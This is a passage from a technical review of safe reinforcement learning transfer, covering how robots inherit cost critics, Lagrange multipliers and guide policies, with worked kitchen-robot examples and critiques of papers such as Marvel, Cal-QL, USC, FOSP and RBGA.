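(The third step of their printed algorithm uses the policy's reward instead of its safety score, which seems to be a misprint.) They prove that λ converges to the best value for mixtures of the old policies. Suppose a fast policy makes 9 sandwiches and breaks 0.3 plates per session, while a slow one makes 4 and breaks none. If the limit is 0.1 broken plates per session, λ settles at the value that makes the two policies equally good after the penalty, which is 5/0.3, or about 17.

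This multiplier can be too high for the target task. If the robot could learn a new policy that makes 8 sandwiches and breaks only 0.05 plates, the best way to stay within the limit would be to mix that policy with the fast one, and λ* would be (9 − 8)/(0.3 − 0.05) = 4. The loop overestimates λ* because the old policies combine speed and safety poorly.

If every old policy exceeds the limit, no mixture of them can satisfy it, so the loop raises λ indefinitely. Feng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some mixture satisfies the limit.

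The experiments tested the method with changed goals and rewards in a grid world, on a simulated arm and in a navigation task. In the grid world, recalculating the multiplier λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Recalculating it less often led to more failures, though still fewer than with either fixed value. These results show that the method can avoid a multiplier that is too low. The grid-world experiment didn't include a fixed value that was too high, so it provides little evidence about over-conservatism.

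### Learning where to start from many tasks

An engineer with a long series of related tasks could also learn good starting values from them. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) learn a starting policy and a learning rate this way in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*. After each task, their method moves the starting policy closer to the policy learned on that task, giving more weight to states that the learned policy visits often.

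For T tasks with M training steps each, they prove that the average loss of reward and the average violation are both at most a constant times:

(1/√M) · √(1/√T + E/T + D²)

E is the total error from using imperfect policies and estimates, and D measures how far the tasks' learned policies are from the best common starting point. The first term shrinks as the learner sees more tasks, but D does not. If the tasks need very different policies, no shared starting point can be close to all of them.

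Their experiments varied the rewards and the dynamics between tasks. Their starting policies reached high reward and low constraint violations faster than the alternatives in Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes, and Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, even when the tasks were not closely related. In Acrobot, a policy pre-trained on one other task earned high reward but violated the constraints. Averaging the policies from earlier tasks worked poorly even when the tasks were similar, possibly because the policies interfered with one another.

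These results don't show whether a learned starting λ would help, because within each task Khattar and colleagues use CRPO, an algorithm with no multiplier. At each step, CRPO estimates the policy's cost. It then updates the policy to improve reward if the estimate is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and to reduce cost otherwise.

CRPO avoids inheriting a wrong multiplier, but it depends more on the cost estimate. If an inherited critic estimates that every policy exceeds the cost limit, CRPO will keep reducing cost and never optimize reward. A starting λ could perhaps be learned from the final values in earlier tasks, but it would be useful only if the new task needed a similar multiplier. Even the optimal multiplier λ* might not be ideal at first, since Stooke and colleagues observe that the best multiplier during training can differ from λ* because the policy is only partly trained.

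### When the cost estimates are wrong

All of these methods adjust λ, the weight on predicted cost, but leave the predictions themselves unchanged. If the critic's only error is to double every cost, a controller that measures real costs can compensate by halving λ.

If the critic is wrong only about some actions, no single multiplier can compensate. Suppose opening a drawer and taking a shortcut past a shelf of glasses would each earn a robot 3 more points than the safest alternative. Opening the drawer has a true cost of 0.05, but the critic predicts 2. The shortcut has a true cost of 0.5, which the critic predicts correctly. The robot will open the drawer only if λ is below 1.5, and it will avoid the shortcut only if λ is above 6. So if λ is low enough for the robot to open the drawer, the robot will also take the shortcut.

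A high λ also magnifies the critic's errors. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from transfer that includes the term ε(1 + λ), where ε is the largest error in the transferred reward and safety predictions. This term is 1.65ε at λ = 0.65 and 1,501ε at λ = 1,500. A better multiplier reduces this magnification but does not remove the error, so the robot still needs a better cost estimate for the drawer to open it while avoiding the shortcut.

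## Recalibrating a cost critic before the new task begins

Suppose again that a critic predicts a cost of 2 for opening a drawer when the true cost is 0.05. An engineer needs to know the source of the error before correcting the estimate, because the source determines which data can remove the error.

The source algorithm may have deliberately raised the critic's cost estimate for opening the drawer, because its log contained no examples of that action. The log still accurately records which plates broke and when, so the engineer can retrain the critic on it and leave out the increase. This retraining doesn't require the robot to enter the new kitchen.

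Alternatively, the drawer in the old kitchen may have been full of wine glasses, while the one in the new kitchen holds bread. The critic's estimate of 2 was correct for the old drawer, so more training on the old log will not change it. Detecting the change requires data from the target task or an engineer who checks the drawer.

Old data are just as uninformative about new dangers. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that safety filters built on learned world models may confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe.

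A new goal in the same kitchen is an intermediate case. The log still records what follows each action, so an engineer can use it to estimate a new policy's costs if it contains the actions that policy takes. Removing the deliberate pessimism first makes sense, because any error that then appears in the target task must come from a real change or from gaps in the log.

### Value pre-alignment

Chen and colleagues remove deliberate pessimism in a step called value pre-alignment, which Marvel carries out between offline and online training. The step keeps the offline policy π₀ fixed and continues training both critics on the log. The cost critic's target becomes:

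c(s,a) + γ · E[Q_c(s′,a′) − α_c log π₀(a′|s′)], with a′ from π₀(·|s′)

The reward critic's target has the same form, with r in place of c and its own weight α. Neither target includes the extra cost CPQ adds to unfamiliar actions or its rule that discards all reward after a flagged action. Apart from the logarithm, the critics now estimate the reward and cost that π₀ would collect. Running π₀ in the environment would give the same information but use up interactions, and it might break plates.

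The logarithm is an entropy term. It raises both predicted reward and predicted cost where π₀ spreads its choices over many actions, which Chen and colleagues interpret as uncertainty. They give it twice as much weight in the reward critic (0.001) as in the cost critic (0.0005). Early in online training λ is small, so the policy mostly follows the reward critic, and a higher reward estimate encourages it to explore.

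The choice of policy to evaluate also matters. Chen and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the logged behaviour, estimated its values, and started online training from the resulting critics. The agent then failed to stay within the cost limit, which they attribute to unsafe behaviour that the imitating policy had copied from the log.

### The error bound

Let Q_c* be the exact solution of the pre-alignment equation for π₀, and let Q_c,K be the cost critic after K rounds of training. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability:

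‖Q_c,K − Q_c*‖ ≤ √(C·ε̃)/(1−γ) + γ^K · ‖Q_c,0 − Q_c*‖

The double bars denote the root-mean-square error over the states and actions that π₀ visits. A matching bound holds for the reward critic.

The last term is the remaining inherited error. With γ = 0.99, it halves every 69 rounds, so an error of 10 falls to about 0.1 after 460 rounds.

The other term does not shrink with more training. C is the largest ratio between how often π₀ takes an action in some state and how often that state and action appear together in the log. If opening the drawer makes up 2% of π₀'s steps but 0.5% of the log, C is at least 4. If it never appears in the log, C is infinite and the bound is useless. ε̃ measures the error from fitting a network to limited data, and it falls as the log grows. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because fitting errors compound from step to step, as deliberate surcharges do.

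The guarantee is weaker than stated because the theorem's definition of ε̃ omits a factor of 1/(1−γ)² that appears in the proof. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10,000, so the log would have to be 10,000 times larger to compensate.

The bound is also of little use for judging over-conservatism, because it averages over what π₀ does, while an overcautious agent is held back by overestimated costs for actions that π₀ avoids. Q_c* is also specific to the environment that produced the log. If the robot has since received better grips, more rounds of pre-alignment bring the critic closer to the cost of lifting plates with the old grips.

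### How well the corrected critics rank costs

To test the critics, Chen and colleagues ran π₀ from many starting states and actions, simulated each ten times, and compared the results with the critics' predictions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put all the starting points in the right order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the predicted order is exactly reversed. Some starting points came from the log and others were random, so the latter often included unfamiliar actions. The table gives the correlation before and after pre-alignment:

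| Critic and environment | Random starts | Starts from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, BallCircle | −0.25 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.83 |
| Cost, CarRun | −0.24 → 0.13 | −0.43 → 0.49 |
| Reward, BallCircle | −0.24 → 0.57 | −0.39 → 0.83 |
| Reward, CarRun | −0.11 → −0.01 | −0.51 → 0.83 |

All eight correlations improved, most of all for starts from the log. On random starts in CarRun, the corrected critics still ranked costs poorly and rewards no better than chance. This is expected because the correction relies on old data.

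A high correlation does not rule out two kinds of error. A critic that predicts exactly double every true cost still has a correlation of 1. The correlation also pools starting points from many states, while a policy has to choose between actions in the same state. A critic could score well just by predicting high costs at the edge of the permitted zone, and still rank the steering actions there incorrectly.

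### Which critic to repair

In the BallCircle ablation described earlier, repairing only the cost critic gave the agent a final reward of 64.1, repairing only the reward critic gave 364.7, and repairing both gave 511.3. Adding the entropy term raised this to 603.9. When Chen and colleagues applied the full method to untrained critics, the agent ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0, far above the cost limit of 20.

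Repairing the cost critic alone left the agent with well under half the offline policy's reward of 166.0, but the same repair added 147 points once the reward critic was correct. Because the repair's effect depends on the state of the reward critic, it's not possible to say what share of the loss each critic caused.

A kitchen robot would run into the same problem. If its cost critic correctly rates the bread drawer as harmless but its reward critic wrongly rates sandwiches as worthless, the robot still has no reason to open the drawer. If instead the reward critic is correct and the cost critic wrongly rates the drawer as dangerous, the predicted reward would favor opening it, and λ would determine how strongly the predicted cost discouraged this.

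Repairing only the reward critic is also risky. In CarRun, it made cost rise sharply past the limit. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent then estimates reward optimistically and neglects cost as it explores.

The contribution of the entropy term is harder to believe. If π₀'s entropy differs by 3 between two regions, a weight of 0.001 changes the reward critic's target by 0.003 per step, or at most 0.3 in total at γ = 0.99. The best BallCircle agent earned about 3 points per step. Such a small term seems unlikely to account for the whole gain of 93 points, and with five seeds some of that gain may be chance. Chen and colleagues also report that changing the two weights made little difference to final performance.

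The failure with untrained critics suggests that the old critics, though wrong, contained useful information. Chen and colleagues point out that pre-alignment allows only a limited number of training steps, which may be too few to learn good values from scratch.

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* nevertheless recommends discarding the old critic. Its method trains only the policy offline, by imitation, then introduces a new critic and warms it up on the offline data for 0.5% of the total training steps. One algorithm reached a success rate of about 0.7 this way on a puzzle task for a simulated robot arm, compared with less than 0.4 when it kept its offline critic. The two approaches performed about equally well on most of the other arm tasks, which came from a different benchmark.

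These experiments had no cost constraint, so a poor new critic could waste time but could not exceed a cost limit. The policy also kept learning during the warm-up, whereas pre-alignment holds it fixed. Both results may therefore be right, and an engineer who can't tolerate violations has more reason to start from the old critics.

### Too much optimism about unfamiliar actions

Pre-alignment can overcorrect. Chen and colleagues found that the realigned critics tend to be overoptimistic about out-of-distribution actions, probably because the log has gaps and the networks generalise imperfectly. Most steps in these logs have zero cost, so without the added penalty a network may well predict low costs for unrecorded actions too.

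Chen and colleagues consider this optimism useful early in online training because it encourages the agent to explore beyond the logged data. It can also cause an initial spike in cost, and they rely on adaptive PID control of λ to reduce it. The spike is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real counter the agent would break plates during it.

Similar optimism has harmed policies in ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no cost constraint. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated critics in much the same way and used them to train the offline policy further. Performance dropped sharply at the start of this training and did not recover. The re-estimated critic often gave its highest value to an action the policy rarely took, and training pushed the policy towards that action.

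Their remedy is to cap the values of less likely actions. If â is the policy's most likely action in state s, the value of any other action a can be at most:

Q(s,â) − α · (log π₀(â|s) − log π₀(a|s))

α is the weight the online algorithm gives to entropy. Suppose the most likely action has a value of 10 and α is 0.2. The cap limits the value of an action that is 20 times less likely to 9.4. If the critic had valued that action at 14, the cap would lower its value by 4.6. Policies trained with the capped critic improved steadily.

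One could apply the same idea to costs by requiring the critic to rate unlikely actions as at least slightly more costly than the most likely one. This would guard against a spike in cost, but it would also restore some of the pessimism that pre-alignment removed. The critic would again rate the drawer as more dangerous than the robot's usual actions, but by a small margin rather than a factor of 40.

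### Fitting predictions to a small target sample

If the task itself has changed, the engineer needs data from the new task. Suppose a robot with new grips makes some trial lifts. The old critic predicts risks of 0.03 for one plate, 0.12 for two and 0.30 for four, while the observed rates are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10. Dividing every prediction by 3 corrects the critic for all three lifts. If the critic is used only to mask actions, the engineer can instead leave its predictions unchanged and raise the threshold ε from 0.1 to 0.3, which permits the same actions as dividing by 3.

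Both corrections assume that the critic still ranks actions correctly by risk. If the new kitchen also has a wet patch by the sink that triples the risk of lifts there, a threshold of 0.3 would permit lifts with a true risk well above 0.1. The engineer would need a separate correction for the area around the sink, and more trials to estimate it.

Accidents are rare, so even a single correction can take many trials. To be 95% confident that an action's risk is below 0.1, the robot must perform the action 29 times without an accident. For a risk below 0.01, it must do so 299 times. These trials must also include actions that the old threshold forbids.

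Some evidence suggests that a small sample of fresh data is more useful than an equally small sample of old data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) introduces Warm-Start RL (WSRL), which runs the frozen offline policy in the environment for 5,000 steps and uses this data to recalibrate the reward critic. Replacing these steps with 5,000 random ones from the offline dataset worked less well, perhaps because many of them had little to do with the task. The fresh steps came from the policy that was about to be fine-tuned, so they covered the states it would visit. This also limits how well the approach can correct over-conservatism, because an overcautious policy won't try the actions it wrongly avoids during the warm-up.

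An agent can also keep adjusting its threshold as it acts. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* does this for a learned safety filter, which switches from the robot's normal policy to a safe one when an action looks too dangerous. The method adjusts the switching criterion based on observed errors in the filter's predictions.

A simple rule of this kind keeps a safety margin around each prediction. It widens the margin by nine units after each outcome that falls outside it and narrows the margin by one after each outcome that falls within it, so that about 10% of outcomes fall outside. The margin therefore shrinks if the filter is more cautious than necessary. But if the filter always blocks an action, there is no prediction error to learn from for that action.

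### Calibrating values during offline training

The methods above repair a critic after offline training. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) instead limits how pessimistic the critic can become during that training. It deals only with reward critics and starts from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

They found that policies trained with CQL often get worse when online training begins, which they call unlearning. Suppose the offline policy would earn 60 points, but the critic estimates 10. The robot then tries a clumsy action that earns 30. Once the critic learns this value, the policy switches to the worse action because 30 is higher than 10. Performance recovers only after the critic has also learned realistic values for the old actions.

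Cal-QL prevents this by requiring that the policy's estimated value be no lower than that of a reference policy, normally the one that collected the data. In the part of the training objective that pushes values down, it replaces Q(s,a) with:

max(Q(s,a), V_ref(s))

V_ref(s) is the reference policy's value, which Cal-QL can usually compute from the recorded rewards. Once an estimate falls below V_ref(s), this part of the objective stops lowering it. In the example, if the recorded behaviour earned 40 points on average, the estimate for the offline policy would stay near 40 or above, and the clumsy action would no longer look better.

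Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand. Online training raised the average score from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL and from 42 to 71 with CQL. Regret, the average shortfall from the best possible performance during online training, was 0.22 with Cal-QL and 0.41 with CQL on a scale from 0 to 1. Cal-QL helped most when the offline data were narrow. With broad data, the estimates were rarely too low to begin with, so Cal-QL behaved much like CQL.

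Unlearning might also explain part of the warm-started agent's early collapse in BallCircle. CPQ lowers reward estimates, so mediocre new actions could have looked better than the offline policy's good ones. If so, some of the agent's apparent caution came from following bad reward estimates into a region that happened to be safe. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The Marvel paper also tests Cal-QL itself with a cost constraint in four environments, using Marvel's adaptive controller for λ. Cal-QL performed reasonably but less well than Marvel, and the paper notes that Cal-QL was not designed for constrained problems. A version for costs might stop raising an unfamiliar action's predicted cost once it reached the reference policy's cost. If the recorded behaviour had a cost of 15 per episode, this version would stop raising the prediction at 15, whereas CPQ can keep raising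 it to 30 under a limit of 20.

Later work has had mixed results with Cal-QL. *FORCE* (2026) uses it for the offline stage of training robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) cautions that a policy trained with Cal-QL can still unlearn when online training starts, and that WSRL depends on the quality of the offline data. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), Cal-QL produced a worse final policy than two alternative methods in every environment compared.

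None of this shows that calibrated values help when the task changes. Nakamoto and colleagues say they did not consider cases where the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks differ.

### Varying caution with uncertainty

A cost critic might not need to be equally pessimistic everywhere. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which concentrates its pessimism on actions that are both unfamiliar and costly.

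For each recorded state and action, USC calculates a score u, which measures how strongly that example could change the critic's parameters. The score is high for an example unlike the others in the batch. USC then weights its pessimism by:

log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

A very familiar action has a score near zero, so the critic learns its cost with little distortion. An action with u = 1.7 has a weight of about 1, or 2 if it also appears to have an above-average cost. The weight multiplies a term that, as printed, raises the predicted cost of the recorded action relative to random alternatives.

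After each update, a refinement step selects the most uncertain examples. It estimates their costs from the nearest examples that the critic predicts confidently, then moves the critic towards these estimates in small steps.

Bethell and colleagues compared USC with an unconstrained learner, a plain safety critic and a conservative one on six simulated tasks. Four of the results, as reward / cost, were:

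| Task | Unconstrained | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The paper's headline reduction in violations, about 40%, matches USC's improvement over the unconstrained learner on CarButton1. The conservative critic reduced cost slightly further there but earned less reward. If the value χ listed with each task is its cost limit, USC exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks, including CarButton1, where the limit would be 5. Its higher reward on that task therefore doesn't prove that the conservative critic was overcautious. FetchReach, a robot-arm reaching task, is better evidence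 of overcaution because both critics kept cost under 5 and USC earned more reward, although the results varied widely.

Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with the true costs across CarGoal2. A policy learns by following the slope of the predicted cost, and the error in that slope was 0.10 for USC, 0.58 for the plain critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas. Its main weakness seems to be that it spreads predicted cost so widely that the slope doesn't guide the policy out of danger.

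Bethell and colleagues report no transfer test. In a new task, USC's uncertainty score could help by identifying where the old critic is least reliable. The refinement step might do harm, though, because at first the nearest confident examples would come from the source task. If most of the plates had been removed from a kitchen, for example, USC could estimate the cost of reaching across the empty counter from examples collected when it was crowded.

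## Fine-tuning during the new task and the risk it takes

The robot can't learn from old records that the drawer in the new kitchen holds bread. It finds out by opening the drawer, and if the old warning was right after all, it breaks some wine glasses. Fine-tuning therefore carries a risk that recalibration on a log avoids. The size of the risk depends on which inherited parts keep learning, which policy controls the robot in the meantime, and how fast the old caution relaxes.

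### What to freeze and what to update

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* has the clearest comparison of frozen and updated parts. Its safety model only gives the policy information and doesn't mask actions or add a penalty. The model outputs probabilities for the number of steps before the agent incurs a cost, for example 0.6 for one step, 0.3 for two and 0.1 for no cost in the near future.

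In the source task, PointButton1, a simulated robot presses buttons in a set order and incurs cost for pressing a wrong button or running into fixed or moving hazards. In the target task, PointGoal1, it drives to a goal and has to stay out of hazardous regions, so both the goal and the hazards change. Freezing the transferred safety model sped up learning for a policy that started from scratch but reduced its final reward. Fine-tuning the model avoided this loss of reward, and the agent also met the cost limit sooner than one that started with an untrained safety model. When the researchers transferred the policy as well, fine-tuning the safety model still gave faster learning and better control of cost than freezing it.

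The policy could have learned to ignore the frozen model's output, but freezing the model still reduced reward somewhat. A policy cannot ignore a frozen critic that masks its actions, so the critic's errors would probably reduce reward more.

A sensible default is to start from the inherited part and keep training it. The cost critic should keep learning, but a constraint model that labels only actual breakage can stay frozen. Updating the critic doesn't correct its estimate for an action the robot never tries, so what chooses the robot's actions during fine-tuning matters as much as which parts are updated.

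### Keeping the old policy as a guide

Directly fine-tuning the old policy overwrites the only safe behaviour the robot has, so several methods leave that policy unchanged and train a new one alongside it.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, first train a "safe guide" in a controlled setting where accidents do no harm. The guide has no task, but it earns reward for the distance it moves at each step and has to stay within a cost limit, so it learns to get around safely. They transfer only this policy to the target task, where a second policy, the student, starts from scratch with its own critics and multiplier.

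In the version that worked best, the student acts from the start of each episode until it incurs a cost, and the guide then acts until the episode ends. In a kitchen, the guide would finish the session after the first broken plate. The student also learns to imitate the guide, because its reward includes the extra term:

λ · log π_guide(a|s)

Here λ is the student's own Lagrange multiplier. If the guide would choose an action 1% of the time, the logarithm of that probability is about −4.6, so at λ = 0.5 the student loses 2.3 points for taking the action. Once the student stays under the cost limit, λ falls and the penalty for departing from the guide shrinks, so an overcautious guide has little lasting influence on a student that is already safe.

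The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks with ten seeds each. The goal was new to the guide, but the hazards kept the same costs. With the guide, the agent stayed within the limit throughout training. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early on, and in the hardest task, with eight hazards in random positions, they never became safe. Yang and colleagues also pre-trained agents on the guide's kind of task and then fine-tuned them directly, but this didn't make them safer and sometimes seemed to hurt. The agent that had inherited a reward critic had particular trouble adapting, which fits the BallCircle results.

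In an ablation where only the guide collected data, training was safe but the student failed to learn a good, safe policy of its own. When only the student collected data, it performed about as well as with the full method but broke the limit early in training. Yang and colleagues also tried a guide trained to act as randomly as the limit allowed, without the reward for distance. It was safe but covered less ground, and its student needed more practice to reach high reward. An overly cautious guide can therefore slow learning even when it can't block the student's actions.

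They prove that the guide stays safe in the target task under two main conditions: the source limit is at least as strict as the target limit, and every policy has the same expected cost in both tasks. New hazards or new dynamics usually break the second condition. The takeover rule also takes effect only after a first accident. That is tolerable if the accident is a broken plate and the limit is on average cost, but not if the accident is a fall down the stairs.

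#### Choosing between two policies by their predicted values

FOSP, the method that Cao and colleagues tested on a robot arm, transfers more. The offline policy is frozen, while the critics and a learned model of the environment carry over and keep learning. At every step, the old policy and a new one each propose an action. The method scores each proposal as

score = Q(s,a)/Q_max − Q_c(s,a)/C_max

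where Q_max and C_max are the largest possible totals of reward and cost. It then draws one of the two at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/α). No schedule retires the old policy, which gives way only as far as the new policy's actions score higher.

The listed value of α is 10, which makes the draw surprisingly even. If rewards are never negative, every score lies between −1 and 1, so the higher-scoring action has at most a 55% chance of being chosen. The new policy therefore gets plenty of experience, with little protection from the old one. Perhaps 10 is the inverse of α, in which case a lead of 0.1 would give the higher-scoring action a 73% chance. Either way, an inherited cost critic that overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions makes the old policy's action more likely to be chosen but never rules out the new one.

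When the task stayed the same, in PointGoal2, replacing this scheme with direct fine-tuning made the switch from offline to online training less stable. Cao and colleagues also trained an agent on data from PointGoal1 and fine-tuned it in PointGoal2, which has more hazards and more kinds of hazard. FOSP earned more reward there than SafeDreamer, with a lower safety cost. The comparison did not include an agent without transfer. It is also a weak test of over-conservatism because the target task was more dangerous than the source task.

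#### Choosing by the allowance that is left

Residual-Budget Guide Arbitration (*RBGA*; Yu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) takes into account how much cost the agent has already incurred in the episode. It transfers only an offline policy, which is competent but not especially careful because it is trained with a standard offline method for ordinary reinforcement learning. The caution comes from a cost estimator that starts untrained and learns in the target environment, so the agent inherits no pessimistic cost estimates.

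While the guide is active, the estimator predicts the cost of the rest of the episode if the agent takes the guide's action and if it takes the new policy's action. Both predictions assume that the agent follows the new policy afterwards. The agent takes the guide's action if its predicted cost is within the remaining allowance and exceeds the new policy's by no more than a margin, which is 1 in the experiments. Otherwise, it takes the new policy's action if that action's predicted cost is within the allowance. If neither cost is within the allowance, it takes the action with the lower predicted cost.

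Suppose the limit is 30 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 22, so 8 remains:

| Predicted cost of guide's action | Predicted cost of new policy's action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.5 | Guide |
| 6 | 4 | New policy |
| 12 | 9 | New policy, as the cheaper of two that don't fit |

This choice does not depend on predicted reward, so the guide can replace a more rewarding action that is just as safe. The loss is temporary because the method phases out the guide. At the start of each episode, it randomly draws the number of steps during which the guide may act. The maximum number it can draw falls steadily from the full 75 steps to zero over the first 40,000 of 100,000 training iterations, after which the new policy acts alone.

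Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the mixture of policies can exceed the cost limit. With their experimental settings and a perfect estimator, the bound initially allows the guide to add up to 37.5 to any violation by the new policy, more than the entire limit of 30. The bound tightens as the guide is phased out, but early in training, safety depends on the method performing better than the bound guarantees.

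In four simulated tasks, two robotic hands passed or threw an object between them while keeping their finger joints within a permitted range. Over three seeds, the method was not overcautious. It kept cost close to the limit and achieved more reward and a higher success rate than six alternatives, including direct fine-tuning and training from scratch. Without the allowance rule, the agent took longer to meet the limit and achieved no more reward. Versions that kept using the guide throughout training did not consistently match those that stopped using it. The task was the same offline and online in all these comparisons, so they don't test the method on a new goal or new hazards.

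### Starting cautiously and relaxing with evidence

Another approach limits how much harm any mistake can do, and loosens that limit as the robot proves itself. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, did this with torque, the turning force of a robot's motors. They assume that the possible damage is proportional to the torque limit T and set:

T = D / p′

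D is the expected damage that the engineer will tolerate, and p′ is a cautious forecast of how often the robot will violate a safety rule, such as tilting a full cup too far. The forecast equals the measured rate plus an allowance for torques that the old limit cut off and another for the change in the policy. With D = 0.5, a measured rate of 40% and allowances totalling 23 percentage points, the new torque limit is about 0.8 newton metres. If the measured rate falls to 5%, the limit rises to about 1.8 newton metres.

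Some of the caution is permanent. With the fine-tuning settings, the allowance for policy change is about 13 percentage points even for a robot that makes no mistakes. At D = 0.5 this does no harm, because such a robot could still use nearly 4 newton metres and the experiment capped torque at 3. At D = 0.2, it could use only 1.6. The limit also rises slowly, by at most 5% per update, so going from 0.1 to 3 newton metres takes at least 70 updates, or about an hour of movement.

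In simulation, Held and colleagues made the parts of the target robot at least ten times lighter than in the source. Their method kept expected damage under the limit, while a fixed torque of 3 newton metres caused much more damage at first. When they left out either allowance, damage exceeded the limit. When they varied D, some runs with small batches of data also exceeded it by chance. A real robot swirling a cup of almonds spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes with the method, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. The results cover damage and spills but not reward, so it is unknown how much reward the robot loses by using lower torque.

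Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, use the agent's uncertainty to determine when it can be less cautious. They train several models of the environment on varied source tasks. In the target task, the agent plans ahead and subtracts a penalty for each predicted step, based on the share of models that predict a high probability of catastrophe. If three of five models predict that a heavy stack will fall, the penalty is 60% of its maximum. As the agent collects data from the target task, the models' predictions vary less, and the penalty should fall if the stack is stable.

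The driving agent trained with cars between 0.05 and 0.10 units wide, then had ten episodes to learn to take a corner in a car 0.20 wide. It was the only agent in the comparison that managed the turn, which it took slowly and wide. On cars as narrow as those in training, it earned slightly less than a version without the penalty, perhaps because it was cautious where it didn't need to be. Caution also had limits far outside the training range, where models can agree with one another and all be wrong. In a pole-balancing task with training lengths below 0.8, nearly every method failed in every episode at lengths of 1.5 and above, and the cautious agent only postponed the failure.

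SPiDR and Wendl and colleagues' race-car experiment, both described earlier, build on similar ideas.

### The price of evidence

As mentioned earlier, 299 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1%. If an action fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, and 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For a risk below 5%, 59 trials without a failure are enough. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to 473 for the 1% bound and 93 for the 5% bound.

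A strict test of this kind can itself cause over-conservatism, because an action will reliably pass a short test only if it is much safer than the standard requires. If opening the drawer has a true risk of 1%, the robot has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without an accident. It would fail the test nearly half the time, even though the drawer is five times safer than required. At a true risk of 0.1%, it would pass 94% of the time.

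Correct warnings take less time to confirm. On the slippery bridge from the earlier example, where each crossing has a true risk of 0.27, the robot would fall on about its fourth attempt on average. An engineer who doesn't know whether a warning is correct therefore faces either a long run of uneventful trials or an early accident.

The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same risk. The policy keeps changing during fine-tuning, so the first ten clean lifts may have been done in a way that the robot no longer uses. The count should restart when the policy is final, or at least after any large change.

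Real robots rarely get this many trials. On two of Cao and colleagues' three arm tasks, the final collision rate was 20%, or 4 collisions in 20 tests, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Even 20 tests without a collision would have shown only that the rate was below 14%.

### Cost spikes at the start

Safety cost often rises when fine-tuning begins because the new policy hasn't yet learned to avoid hazards, recalibrated critics may underestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, and the penalty multiplier λ takes time to adjust. Reporting only the final policy's cost omits this early rise.

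The real arm's collision rates give a rough idea of the risk. During fine-tuning, it collided in 40%, 45% and 40% of tests on the three new tasks. Those rates were lower than before fine-tuning, so there was no spike, but they are far above the nearly zero violations that Cao and colleagues aim for. Collisions this frequent are tolerable when the arm hits obstacles on a table, but they would be too dangerous for a person working next to it.

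Whether the extra breakage is worthwhile depends on how long the robot will work afterwards. Suppose fine-tuning takes 100 sessions and the robot breaks 0.3 plates in each, against a limit of 0.1, so it breaks 20 plates more than allowed. If one plate is worth five sandwiches, those 20 plates are worth 100 sandwiches. If fine-tuning raises the robot's output from four sandwiches per session to nine, the robot makes up the loss in 20 sessions. But if the limit also applies during training, the engineer can't accept the extra breakage and needs a guide or a slower start.

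### Unlearning a real hazard

Fine-tuning can also erase a correct warning. Suppose the robot has learned to keep away from a shelf of glasses. During fine-tuning it never goes near the shelf, so all its new records show zero cost. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, training it on these records can also lower the cost it predicts near the shelf. Eventually the network predicts that the shelf is safe, and the robot has to break glasses to relearn the danger.

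Trying the action doesn't always prevent this mistake. If reaching past the shelf causes an accident once in a thousand times, a robot that reaches past it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no accidents.

The most relevant evidence is an experiment in which Cao and colleagues varied the proportions of safe and unsafe behaviour in the offline data. Too much safe data led to a policy that earned high reward but often violated the constraints, and too much unsafe data made the policy overly conservative. They attribute both results to unbalanced data, which keeps the learned model from predicting costs accurately. A robot that behaves safely adds mostly safe data as it practises, so fine-tuning could lead to more violations in the same way, though the experiment didn't test this.

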